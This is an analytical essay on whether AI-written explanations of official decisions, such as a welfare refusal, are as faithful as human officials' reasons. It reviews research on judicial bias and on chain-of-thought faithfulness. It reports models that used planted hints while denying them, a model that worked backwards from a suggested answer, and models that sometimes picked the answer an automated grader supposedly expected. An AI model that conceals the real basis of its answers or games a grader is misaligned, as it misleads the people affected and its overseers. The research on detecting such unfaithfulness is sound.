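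Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, start from the view that judges rarely reveal an influence they know to be improper. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, they confirmed that factors outside the law could affect decisions, then examined how the judges justified the results. The judges had a range of legal techniques for doing so. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons support the result, as Slosser and Olsen recommend, would probably approve many of these judgments.

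The experiments also don't show how often stated reasons are wrong. Each judge saw only one general, so the results show a difference between groups but not which judges the general's character influenced. Taken at face value, a gap of nine points means that at least nine judges in a hundred would have ruled differently on the other general. The number would be higher if some judges leaned the opposite way. But the rest may have decided on the grounds they gave. Even with the much larger American gap, about half the judges may have given reasons that were complete in this respect.

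### Parole and lunch

Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* mentions food breaks alongside the defendant's appearance and the weather. The claim about food breaks comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), the most famous study of irrelevant influences on judges. Shai Danziger and colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who led parole boards. Two food breaks divided each working day into three sessions. The boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate then fell steadily, almost to zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break.

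If tiredness or hunger caused this, it would be a clear example of a factor that affects decisions but that nobody regards as a reason. But cases were not randomly assigned to times of day, and their order could have produced much of the pattern. In a reply the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that boards tried to hear all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded in about 15% of cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the effect remained after they accounted for legal representation.

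Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge who can roughly foresee how long a case will last, and who avoids starting a long one just before lunch, will tend to end each session with refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of time management could produce a sharp decline in favourable rulings even if hunger had no effect. The parole study is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment with the two generals, which assigned a general to each judge at random. The parole study also did not test self-knowledge, since nobody asked the judges whether they thought the time of day had affected them.

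### Does writing reasons help?

The English Court of Appeal said in *Flannery* that having to give reasons concentrates the mind. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this on serving Chinese judges. Some read material designed to make them feel negatively towards a defendant. The material influenced judges significantly less when they had to write down their reasons before deciding than when they decided straight away. This supports *Flannery*, at least when judges write their reasons first.

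A second experiment found that making judges wait and deliberate had a similar effect, so the benefit may come more from the extra thought than from the writing itself. In a third, Liu had judges delegate the writing of reasons, much as some judges have their law clerks draft opinions, and this reinforced the bias. An official who decides a claim and then asks a language model for a suitable letter delegates in a similar way. If the result carries over to such officials, using the model could make their decisions worse even when it writes better letters than they do.

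Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that earlier experiments on reason-giving dealt with bias and did not test whether giving reasons makes judges follow formal legal rules more closely. Whether written reasons become more accurate is also a separate question. In Liu's first experiment, the reasons may have become more accurate because the improper influence shrank, without the judges gaining insight into any influence that remained.

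### The feeling of understanding

Even if officials are partly opaque, people may not notice. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) argues that people overestimate how well they understand decisions, and do so more when a person makes the decision than when an algorithm does. The paper relies on an older finding that people think they know how a familiar device works until someone asks them to explain it.

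In three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, they asked people how well they understood a decision process, on a scale from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). The process was a judge or an algorithm assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter or an algorithm assessing video interviews, or a radiologist or an algorithm reading scans. Half the participants gave their rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something. The average ratings were:

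| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Without the explanation task, people felt that they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, but after it the two ratings were nearly the same. The gap also narrowed for recruiters, but people still rated their understanding of recruiters 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm.

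Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume another person does the same. In one experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending and others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy overestimated their understanding of the judge more, but the message made no significant difference for the algorithm. In another experiment, asking people to describe how they differed from a radiologist reduced their initial rating of how well they understood a radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25.

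Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that lawyers can challenge an official's account partly because they think much as officials do. But feeling that we think like someone may make their decisions seem clearer to us than they are. Lawyers, however, share training with the officials they challenge and have a file and a letter to work from. The participants had almost no information about the decision-maker, and Bonezzi and colleagues limit their conclusions to such situations.

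The ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision. Nobody checked the participants' explanations against how judges or algorithms actually decide, so a fall in the rating shows that participants lost confidence, not how much they understood at first. The experiments therefore cannot establish that every decision-maker is inscrutable, although Bonezzi and colleagues describe both people and algorithms as black boxes. They support this description partly by saying that judges have no obligation to explain how they make decisions. Judges don't have to explain their mental processes, but many must give reasons, which a reader can compare with the evidence and with other cases.

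A defender of the analogy argument can fairly use this research against anyone who assumes that a caseworker's letter must be a true record of her thinking. But premise 3 also needs a standard for AI systems to match, and the research does not provide one, because it does not measure how often the stated reasons for an official decision leave out an operative one. The 26% figure is the rate at which people noticed swapped photographs, and the nine points are a difference between two groups of judges. The experimenters also did not follow participants afterwards to see whether a reason they gave affected how they decided the next case. It may be easier to measure how faithful a model's reasons are than how faithful a person's are, because experimenters can give a language model the same file many times with one detail changed, while a judge would remember the first version.

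## How well AI models report why they decided

Since at least 2023, researchers have repeated questions to language models with one detail changed. They have found that reliability varies, partly because "the model's explanation" can mean several different texts. A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, and this can help produce the decision because everything the model has already written affects what it writes next. An account that the model gives after the decision, when someone asks why it refused Parent A's claim, cannot have helped produce it. A second system can also supply an account, as Norvig expected, by reading the file and the refusal and working out what probably connects them, much as a colleague might do for a caseworker. The letter to Parent A could come from any of these, and she could not tell which.

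### The hint test

The most common test gives a model a reason to choose an answer and checks whether its explanation reports that reason. Suppose a researcher asks a model 500 multiple-choice questions, then asks each one again with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. She keeps only the questions where the model changed its answer to the hinted one, because she has evidence that the hint made the difference only in those cases. If there are 120 such questions and the model's explanation acknowledges the hint in 66 of them, the model's faithfulness rate is 66 out of 120, or 55%. The other 380 questions do not count, even if the model discussed the hint and rejected it.

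Some of those 120 answers may have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which is sceptical of both the explanations models give and the usual tests of them, points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. It therefore warns against treating a single run as definitive. If 10 of the 120 answers would have changed anyway, the hint did not influence them, so their explanations should not be expected to mention it. Assuming that none did, the rate becomes 66 out of 110, or 60%. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the request may change the decision being explained.

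### From 25% to 90%

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to questions, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and still used the hint. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings made a similar mistake.

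Those later experiments tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the best-known hint test of such models, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the same study's rates as 1–20%, presumably because the results varied so much between settings.

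Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. He left one kind out of this analysis, and the other five changed 10,276 answers. A judge model classified each chain of thought by whether it depended on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

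DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. This does not necessarily mean the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

The choice of judge also matters. Young classified the same chains by a second method, which first searched for telling words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three judge models. The results for each hint were:

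| What the hint told the model | Single judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

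The problem is clearest with the professor. Almost every chain of thought seems to have mentioned him, but the single judge classed only about half as relying on him. A decision letter can similarly cite a doctor's note without revealing that the note settled the matter, much like the refusal that the Danish Ombudsman criticised. Young did not check either method against chains labelled by people, so we do not know which is more accurate.

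Models seem more likely to acknowledge a hint that looks improper than one that appeals to authority or to their own past choices. Young also reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern held for welfare claims, a model might tell a caseworker about a suspicious note in the file but not about a colleague's suggestion that it had followed.

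The answer that a model shows its user is less informative than its chain of thought. In a rougher comparison using only keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. But he told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it, so they may simply have left out most of their working. Whatever the reason, a municipality that kept the letter and deleted the chain of thought would lose most of the evidence. In *Foster*, too, the prosecutors' notes revealed what their answers in court had left out.

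### Incomplete or untrue?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model that leaves out the hint may still have described part of its reasoning correctly. A network spreads its computation over many units, so no short text could include everything that affected the result.

The researchers first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then examined the failures with other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean that the chain had contributed to it. By this standard, more than 20% of the failed chains were faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. In another, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn a single step of its reasoning,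 and checked the answer again. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

These tests measure whether the text contributed to the answer, not whether it names the operative reasons. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can act partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it. The professor's opinion might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for C, which might then lead it to answer C. Similarly, Lars's dislike of Parent A might make him read the medical evidence unfavourably, and that reading might persuade him to refuse. His letter would then describe considerations that contributed to the decision but omit the one that tipped it.

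How serious the omission is depends on the law. In *South Bucks*, the House of Lords allowed the planning inspector to leave out considerations outside the main issues. A hint that changed the answer is more important than those considerations. If a lender's software refused a loan because of such a factor, Regulation B would require the lender to disclose it as a principal reason, and a true but incomplete list of reasons would not comply.

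Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely a model was to acknowledge the hint at least once in a given number of attempts. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 90% in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations were often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model with just a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint on each attempt would also reach about 90% in 16. Parent A receives one letter, so the chance on a single attempt matters more to her. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for hints in attached data or in marks beside an option.

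Another objection is that ordinary files contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments leaves out part of why the model answered as it did, because something other than the facts about the rivers must have produced the second yes. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

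### Explanations that help predict

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) think the hint test is becoming less useful because newer models fall for hints less often. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

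In their experiment, a model reads a profile, such as a description of a patient, and says whether the patient has heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar profile that differs in one or two features and guesses what the first model will say about it. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If it is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 83% with it, the explanation has removed 8 of the 25 points of error, a gain of 32%. In general:

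gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (100% − accuracy without it)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of profiles and questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. The measure also fits the legal uses of an explanation better than the hint test does, because it tests whether an explanation shows how different facts would change the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked for explanations that show this, and the CJEU suggested them for credit profiles. Parent A also wants to know how a new doctor's note would affect the decision.

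But most of the predictors' errors remain despite these gains. Some are unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%.

Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, misled all five of the researchers' predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Like the collateral in Norvig's loan example, the principle could have justified the first choice but was not the reason for it.

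The dilemma is an atypical example of a misleading explanation. When models predicted people's incomes, changes to education and occupation were more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changes to race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts and were not hiding a social bias. The models' explanations were also far less useful for moral dilemmas (an average gain of 6.0%) than for diabetes (42.8%). That is worrying for decisions such as whether a child's illness is "serious", which require a value judgement as well as an understanding of the medical facts.

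In the experiment, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, where both models had given the same answer. The original explanation was always better on average, but not by much. For the GPT-5 family, the gains were 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For Google's Gemma 3 family, they were 35.0% and 33.2%. The substitutes therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people mostly explain themselves as an onlooker would, and these models seem to do so too, with a small amount of self-knowledge.

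### What the model computed

The tests so far compare a model's words with its answers. Researchers can sometimes use mechanistic interpretability to compare those words with the computation that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that its last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had got this answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

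That is the method children learn at school, and a model can learn to describe it from the many descriptions in its training data. It learns to do the sum through a different process, so its description need not match its method. The description is a good justification, because anyone who follows it will see that 95 is correct, but it isn't how the model got the answer. The model therefore did well on the first reading of premise 3, which asks only for a good justification, and badly on the second. The mismatch does no harm in addition, since both methods give the same result, but it would matter if the model's actual and described methods could lead to different decisions on Parent A's claim.

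In another case the chain of thought was misleading. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. They also told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The trace showed that the model worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5 to get 0.8, which it wrote as the cosine. It then presented its working as if it led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8, which supports their account.

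The same tools also found cases where the model's explanation matched what it had computed. On an easier problem, the model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it did. A medical example is closer to Parent A's file. The model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had to pick one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that her condition suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had become active before it answered, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, a symptom of another possible condition.

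These cases show that a model's account of its own computation can be right or wrong, but not how often it is right. The researchers presented examples in which their method had worked, and they usually had a good idea of what they were looking for. They also studied a small model from 2024.

### Evidence of self-knowledge

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different considerations. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One of them, Macbeth, chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each respect a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 of each person's choices but never the weights.

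The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights they were using from these. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models were not just guessing what most people want in a flat. They also could not have worked out their weights from their choices, because those were in other conversations.

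A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. A lender that relied on such reports could easily name the wrong factor as the main reason for a refusal. But Plunkett and colleagues improved the reports by training the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people. When they tested the models on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them. None of the human experiments described so far included comparable training, although a good interviewer did help people notice swapped photographs.

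Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. A model might learn a preference and a description of that preference at the same time, and then give the description without using the preference to produce it. This may not matter to a lender as long as the description is accurate. However, the reports describe a tendency over many choices, and an applicant wants to know the reason for one decision. A model that normally gives income the most weight could still reject her application for another reason.

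In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal source of such reports. They searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of internal activity that make the model more likely to use a particular word, immediately or later. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for soccer was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

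They then divided the model's internal representation of various concepts into a part made up of these patterns and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. But swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They also repeated a test from earlier research on introspection, in which they told the model that someone may have planted a thought in its activity and asked what it noticed. The model named the planted concept in most trials. For example, it reported lightning when they planted the pattern for lightning.

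This is evidence of real self-knowledge, because the model's report changed when the researchers changed what was happening inside it. However, Anthropic notes in a plain-language summary of the research that the reportable part is not involved in most of what a model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. If punctuation in the case notes affected Parent A's refusal through processes outside that part, the model might be unable to report it.

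One of the experiments shows how hard it is to tell a report from a fresh guess. The researchers gave the model a passage about past events. When they asked it to continue the passage, it correctly used the past tense, but the pattern for the word "past" did not appear. The pattern appeared only when they asked when the events took place, so the question affected whether the model had a word for the tense ready. If a municipality asks a model why it refused a claim, the model may likewise reread the file with that question in mind and give a correct reason without retrieving it from the original decision. People may do this too, and an appeal body would find it equally hard to detect.

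### Comparing models with people

The hint test works much like the experiment with the stockings. In both, the experimenters introduce an influence, confirm from the choices that it had an effect and check who mentions it. None of the shoppers named the position of the stockings, while Young's models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints. This does not show that models are better than people at identifying what influenced them, because the hints were stated plainly in the question, and an expert's opinion is something a sensible person might accept as a reason. The position of the stockings was not stated, and it is not a sensible reason to choose a pair. The closest equivalent in Young's study was moving the hinted option to the top of the list, which changed only 186 answers. Young left it out of the comparison between hints, partly because it involved no specific wording that his word search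 could look for.

Like the swapped photographs, the hint about an earlier conversation attributes a choice to someone who never made it. Models acknowledged this hint least often. But the people with the photographs had to explain the false choice, whereas the models could answer their question without addressing it.

The experiments with judges are even harder to compare with the hint test, because that test starts by identifying the answers that the hint changed, and nobody could identify the judges whose decisions the general's character had changed. The nine-point difference between the groups of judges therefore does not measure the same thing as a faithfulness rate, and neither figure measures the share of all decisions that come with false reasons. For example, if punctuation determined 20 of a municipality's 1,000 refusals, and the model's letters disclosed this in 70% of those cases,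 six letters would omit it. A caseworker who let an improper influence decide only five refusals would write fewer misleading letters, even without ever disclosing that influence.

Plunkett and colleagues' method would be easier to apply to both caseworkers and models. Researchers could give a caseworker and a model the same large set of invented claims, calculate from their decisions how much weight each gave to every factor, and compare this with the weights they reported. The caseworker would not have to see the same claim twice, so her memory would not affect the result. The claims would need to include some factors that should not count, such as the tone of the application, because people and models may both report respectable influences more readily. None of the experiments described here compared officials with a model in this way.

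Researchers could test premise 3 on its second reading, but these results neither confirm nor refute it. The premise is also too general, because it covers all AI systems alike, and Young's models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% on the same questions. A municipality that wants to rely on the premise would need results for the model it uses and for claims like Parent A's. Good results on exam questions or medical profiles would not be enough, because the same models' explanations revealed little about their moral choices.

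## What a person takes on by giving a reason

Even if tests showed that the municipality's model reports the actual reasons for its decisions as reliably as a caseworker does, a critic could object that nobody is answerable for the model's letter. A caseworker who signs a refusal commits herself to deciding similar claims the same way, and putting the reason in writing may make her more likely to do so. Parent A also learns from her letter that somebody considered the claim. If the decision was bad, other people can question her, overrule her or punish her. These are separate arguments against treating the two letters alike, and some are easier to answer than others.

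Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) make the broadest version of the objection in *The Case Against Explainability*. They found that the law requires reasons for four purposes: to make decisions better and fairer, to help people challenge them, to respect people as able to think for themselves, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. In their view, the explanations that software generates for the people it affects serve only the last of these.

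Their main argument is that the law uses reason-giving to restrain human judgement. An official who has to explain herself slows down and thinks about what colleagues and appeal bodies will say. An algorithm does neither, and it doesn't use the explanation that another program produces for its prediction. They accept that a duty to explain might affect the people who design and use the software, but guess that this effect is small. It may be larger than they think, because a lender that has to name the factors its system scored has a good reason to remove any it would be ashamed to name.

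They also doubt that such explanations help anyone to challenge a decision. Tools such as LIME produce clues for engineers, often as charts that a layperson cannot read, and a lender has little reason to help a rejected applicant. A language model's letter is much easier to read than a chart, which somewhat weakens this part of their complaint. But readable letters make their worry about authority more serious. They cite research in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong answers, and in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. A well-written letter might persuade Parent A not to appeal against a bad refusal.

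### Treating like cases alike

Someone who gives a reason typically provides a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself", as the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote in 1994 in a passage that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote. Suppose the caseworker tells Parent A that the child should recover within six months, so the illness is not long-term. Her reason applies to every child with the same outlook. If she then grants a claim for another child who should recover within five months, Parent A can ask why. The caseworker has to find a relevant difference between the children, reconsider Parent A's claim, or admit that six months was not her real standard.

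A language model makes no such commitment. Writing the letter does not change its weights, and if the municipality handles each claim in a separate conversation, the model has no record of its letter to Parent A, so it could use six months as the standard today and three months tomorrow.

But Parent A's complaint does not depend on anybody's memory. She can compare the two letters whoever wrote them, and an appeal body can ask the municipality to explain the difference. People do not always follow earlier reasons either. In the war crimes experiments, precedent had little measurable effect on judges, although the precedents were another court's decisions, not their own. A municipality could give its model the earlier letters with each new file, or search for refusals that conflict with recent awards. Neither these measures nor human caseworkers can guarantee consistency.

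A change of model is harder to deal with. If the provider updates the model, the municipality might start treating five-month illnesses as long-term even though nobody there decided to change the practice. Caseworkers leave too, but a successor can read the old files and ask colleagues how they understand "long-term". A new model can read the old letters if somebody supplies them, but it may still apply the same words differently.

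Before switching models, the municipality could run 200 old claims through the new one. If 14 of them came out differently, someone would have to decide whether those results corrected mistakes or departed from a standard that the municipality still wanted to apply. That decision depends on what the municipality has told earlier applicants and is willing to stand by, so it can't be left to the model. People can therefore hold a model to its earlier reasons only if the municipality keeps the letters, checks new decisions against them and treats the standards as its own.

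### Living up to a reason

Giving a reason may also change the person who gives it. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often invent reasons after deciding, but argues that they then tend to live up to them, an effect philosophers call mindshaping. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience knows that others will criticise her if she soon hires someone equally inexperienced. She therefore pays more attention to experience, and a reason that was false about her first decision becomes a fairly good guide to her later ones.

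Peters supports this with later versions of the swapped-photograph experiment. When researchers asked the people they had tricked to choose again between the same two faces, those people kept picking the face they had defended, not the one they had first preferred. In another study, participants rated a political statement, and the researchers falsely told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice and defended it. A week later their attitudes were still different, especially if they had given reasons.

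These results show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but not that they apply the same reason to new cases, such as a caseworker's next claim. To fill this gap, Peters argues that people seldom accuse one another of ignoring the reasons they give, so those reasons must usually be reliable. But such accusations may be rare because nobody has the evidence to make them. Two parents whom Lars treated differently, for example, would not see each other's letters. Peters's argument works better for courts and hospitals, where he notes that colleagues often check each other's decisions.

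Even where giving a reason changes how someone makes later decisions, the change comes too late for the first person affected. Peters imagines software that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate program wrongly reports that the software used age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The error will persist until a programmer corrects it. A judge who made the same false report could start deciding by age, which would make her explanation true for later defendants. The first defendant would still have lost his liberty because of his ethnicity and been given a false reason. American law on jury selection would not excuse a prosecutor for removing a juror because of race just because he later began to follow the reason he gave.

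The contrast with AI also depends on the system's design. Peters had in mind a complex model that makes the decisions and a simpler program, such as LIME, that explains them without affecting the model. If the simpler program controlled the model, he argues, nobody would need the complex model, and its extra accuracy would be lost. A language model can write both the reasons and the decision, and its chain of thought can affect what it decides. A developer could also train a model to decide in line with the reasons it gives, much as Plunkett and colleagues trained models to describe their preferences more accurately. Peters says only that explanation systems "currently" cannot make decisions match the reasons given. But the model would not change its decisions to avoid criticism, as the recruiter does. Somebody would have to notice that its decisions didn't match its reasons and arrange the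 training.

Peters adds that an expert's hunches can originate in good reasons. A doctor learns the reasons for a diagnosis, practises until she makes it automatically, and may later be unable to state them. Peters contrasts this with machine learning, in which the system finds correlations by itself, though he grants that people can absorb prejudices the same way they absorb good practice. The contrast is less sharp for a language model, which learns partly from texts in which experts explain their reasoning.

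Peters's practical warning applies to both kinds of system. People trust reasons partly because they expect the person giving a reason to act on it in future. When software writes in the same style, people trust it too, without the same grounds. Peters would tell people about the difference, but admits that this could also make them distrust systems that are usually right.

### Whether anyone considered the claim

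Parent A might also feel that the municipality owes it to her to have someone weigh her circumstances before it uses its power over her. Reasons are a sign that someone has done so. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's claim that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". They point out that reasons matter in this way even when no further appeal is possible, because the loser can still criticise them in public. They leave open whether a machine can acknowledge a person's agency.

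Refusal letters often include a sentence such as "we have carefully considered your application". If a model handled the claim and no person looked at it, that sentence is misleading, even if the refusal is sound. The municipality could delete the sentence, but Parent A would still not get the attention she wanted.

One reply is that hurried caseworkers do not give claims much consideration either. That may be true, but a caseworker who only skims a file has neglected part of her job, and her manager can tell her to do it properly. A better reply is that people can do much of the considering in advance. If the municipality's staff discuss what should count as long-term and write a rule, software can apply the rule without disrespecting anyone. Few parents would mind if a computer checked whether their child was under 18. Such a rule is harder to write for "serious", because staff cannot foresee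 every way an illness might affect a family.

The argument therefore supports having a person read the claims that call for a value judgement. It does not support mechanistic interpretability, because an analysis of the model's features could show which parts of the file affected the refusal, but not that anyone had considered Parent A's situation.

### Penalties for something without motives

Officials who give bad reasons may lose an appeal, their reputation or their job. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think reason-giving works largely because of such pressures, none of which affects an algorithm. Zerilli, who helped to develop the argument from Dennett's three stances, has suggested why this might not matter. In a 2022 article that Peters discusses, he proposed that explanations of software could be more accurate than people's explanations of themselves, partly because software has no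 motive to deceive. A similar argument could apply to penalties, which keep officials honest because officials have interests of their own. A machine without such interests would not need penalties.

This is right about someone like Lars, and a model does not dislike Parent A or hope for promotion. But a system can depart from its task without any such motive. In Young's hint tests, models sometimes switched to the answer that an automated grader supposedly expected, although their task was to answer the question. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the user asked for. The tests used only exam questions, whereas an AI agent, which carries out a long task by itself and can use other software, has many more opportunities to do something nobody asked for.

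The lack of selfish motives therefore removes one need for penalties, but someone still has to find and correct the model's mistakes. Retraining can do part of what a penalty does for an official, since it changes how the model behaves in future, but it doesn't help anyone the model has already harmed. Parent A may want an apology or compensation, and a model would lose nothing by providing either.

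### When the institution answers

The municipality can provide both. Slosser and Olsen already regard the reasons for an administrative decision as the institution's, and Olsen and colleagues think it is enough that the municipality is responsible. On this view, the model is a tool like the municipality's word processor and does not need to be answerable.

The philosopher Maclure, whose argument Peters summarises, also emphasises institutions but draws the opposite conclusion. He holds that judicial norms and social checks make up for the limits of individual minds, and that automated decisions lack both. But a municipality can keep its appeal body when it starts using a model. If the same people can review the model's refusals with the same powers, Maclure's point supports the analogy argument, though it counts against a municipality that uses the software to get rid of its reviewers.

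However, bearing the consequences is only one part of answerability. The municipality can stand by a letter and pay compensation without understanding its model. Answering questions about the refusal is harder. If a caseworker wrote the letter, her manager can ask her what she meant by "long-term" and whether she read the second doctor's note. Her answer may be wrong, but she can draw on her memory of writing the letter. If the manager asks the model, it will produce more text, which may be a new guess based on the file. Unless the municipality kept a record of how the model handled the claim, or has tested how it handles similar ones, it may have no better explanation to give Parent A.

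People also cannot question an institution about a tool if they do not know it used one. Thomas Elsbury, a British specialist in tax relief for research, noticed how uniform the rejection letters from the tax authority, HMRC, had become and suspected that AI was involved. He filed a freedom of information request in December 2023. According to Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, HMRC refused to confirm or deny using AI, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters, and the information regulator agreed. A tribunal overruled both in 2025 because it considered the public interest in transparency more important. HMRC was legally responsible for the letters throughout, but that did not help Elsbury find out how it produced them.

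### Signing what a model drafted

Many decisions will have both a human signature and some machine-written text. If a caseworker reads Parent A's file, agrees with the model's draft and is ready to defend it, she has made its reasons her own, and others can hold her to them. But if she was undecided until she saw the draft, the model's recommendation was one of the actual reasons for her decision, and the letter may leave that out.

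An official's signature is worth much less if she has not read the letter, because she would learn the reasons given in her name only when Parent A complained. In *Pintarich*, the official had not read the letter that went out, and the court allowed the tax office to disown it. Even an official who reads the draft may use it badly. Liu found that judges became more biased when they decided first and left the writing of reasons to someone else.

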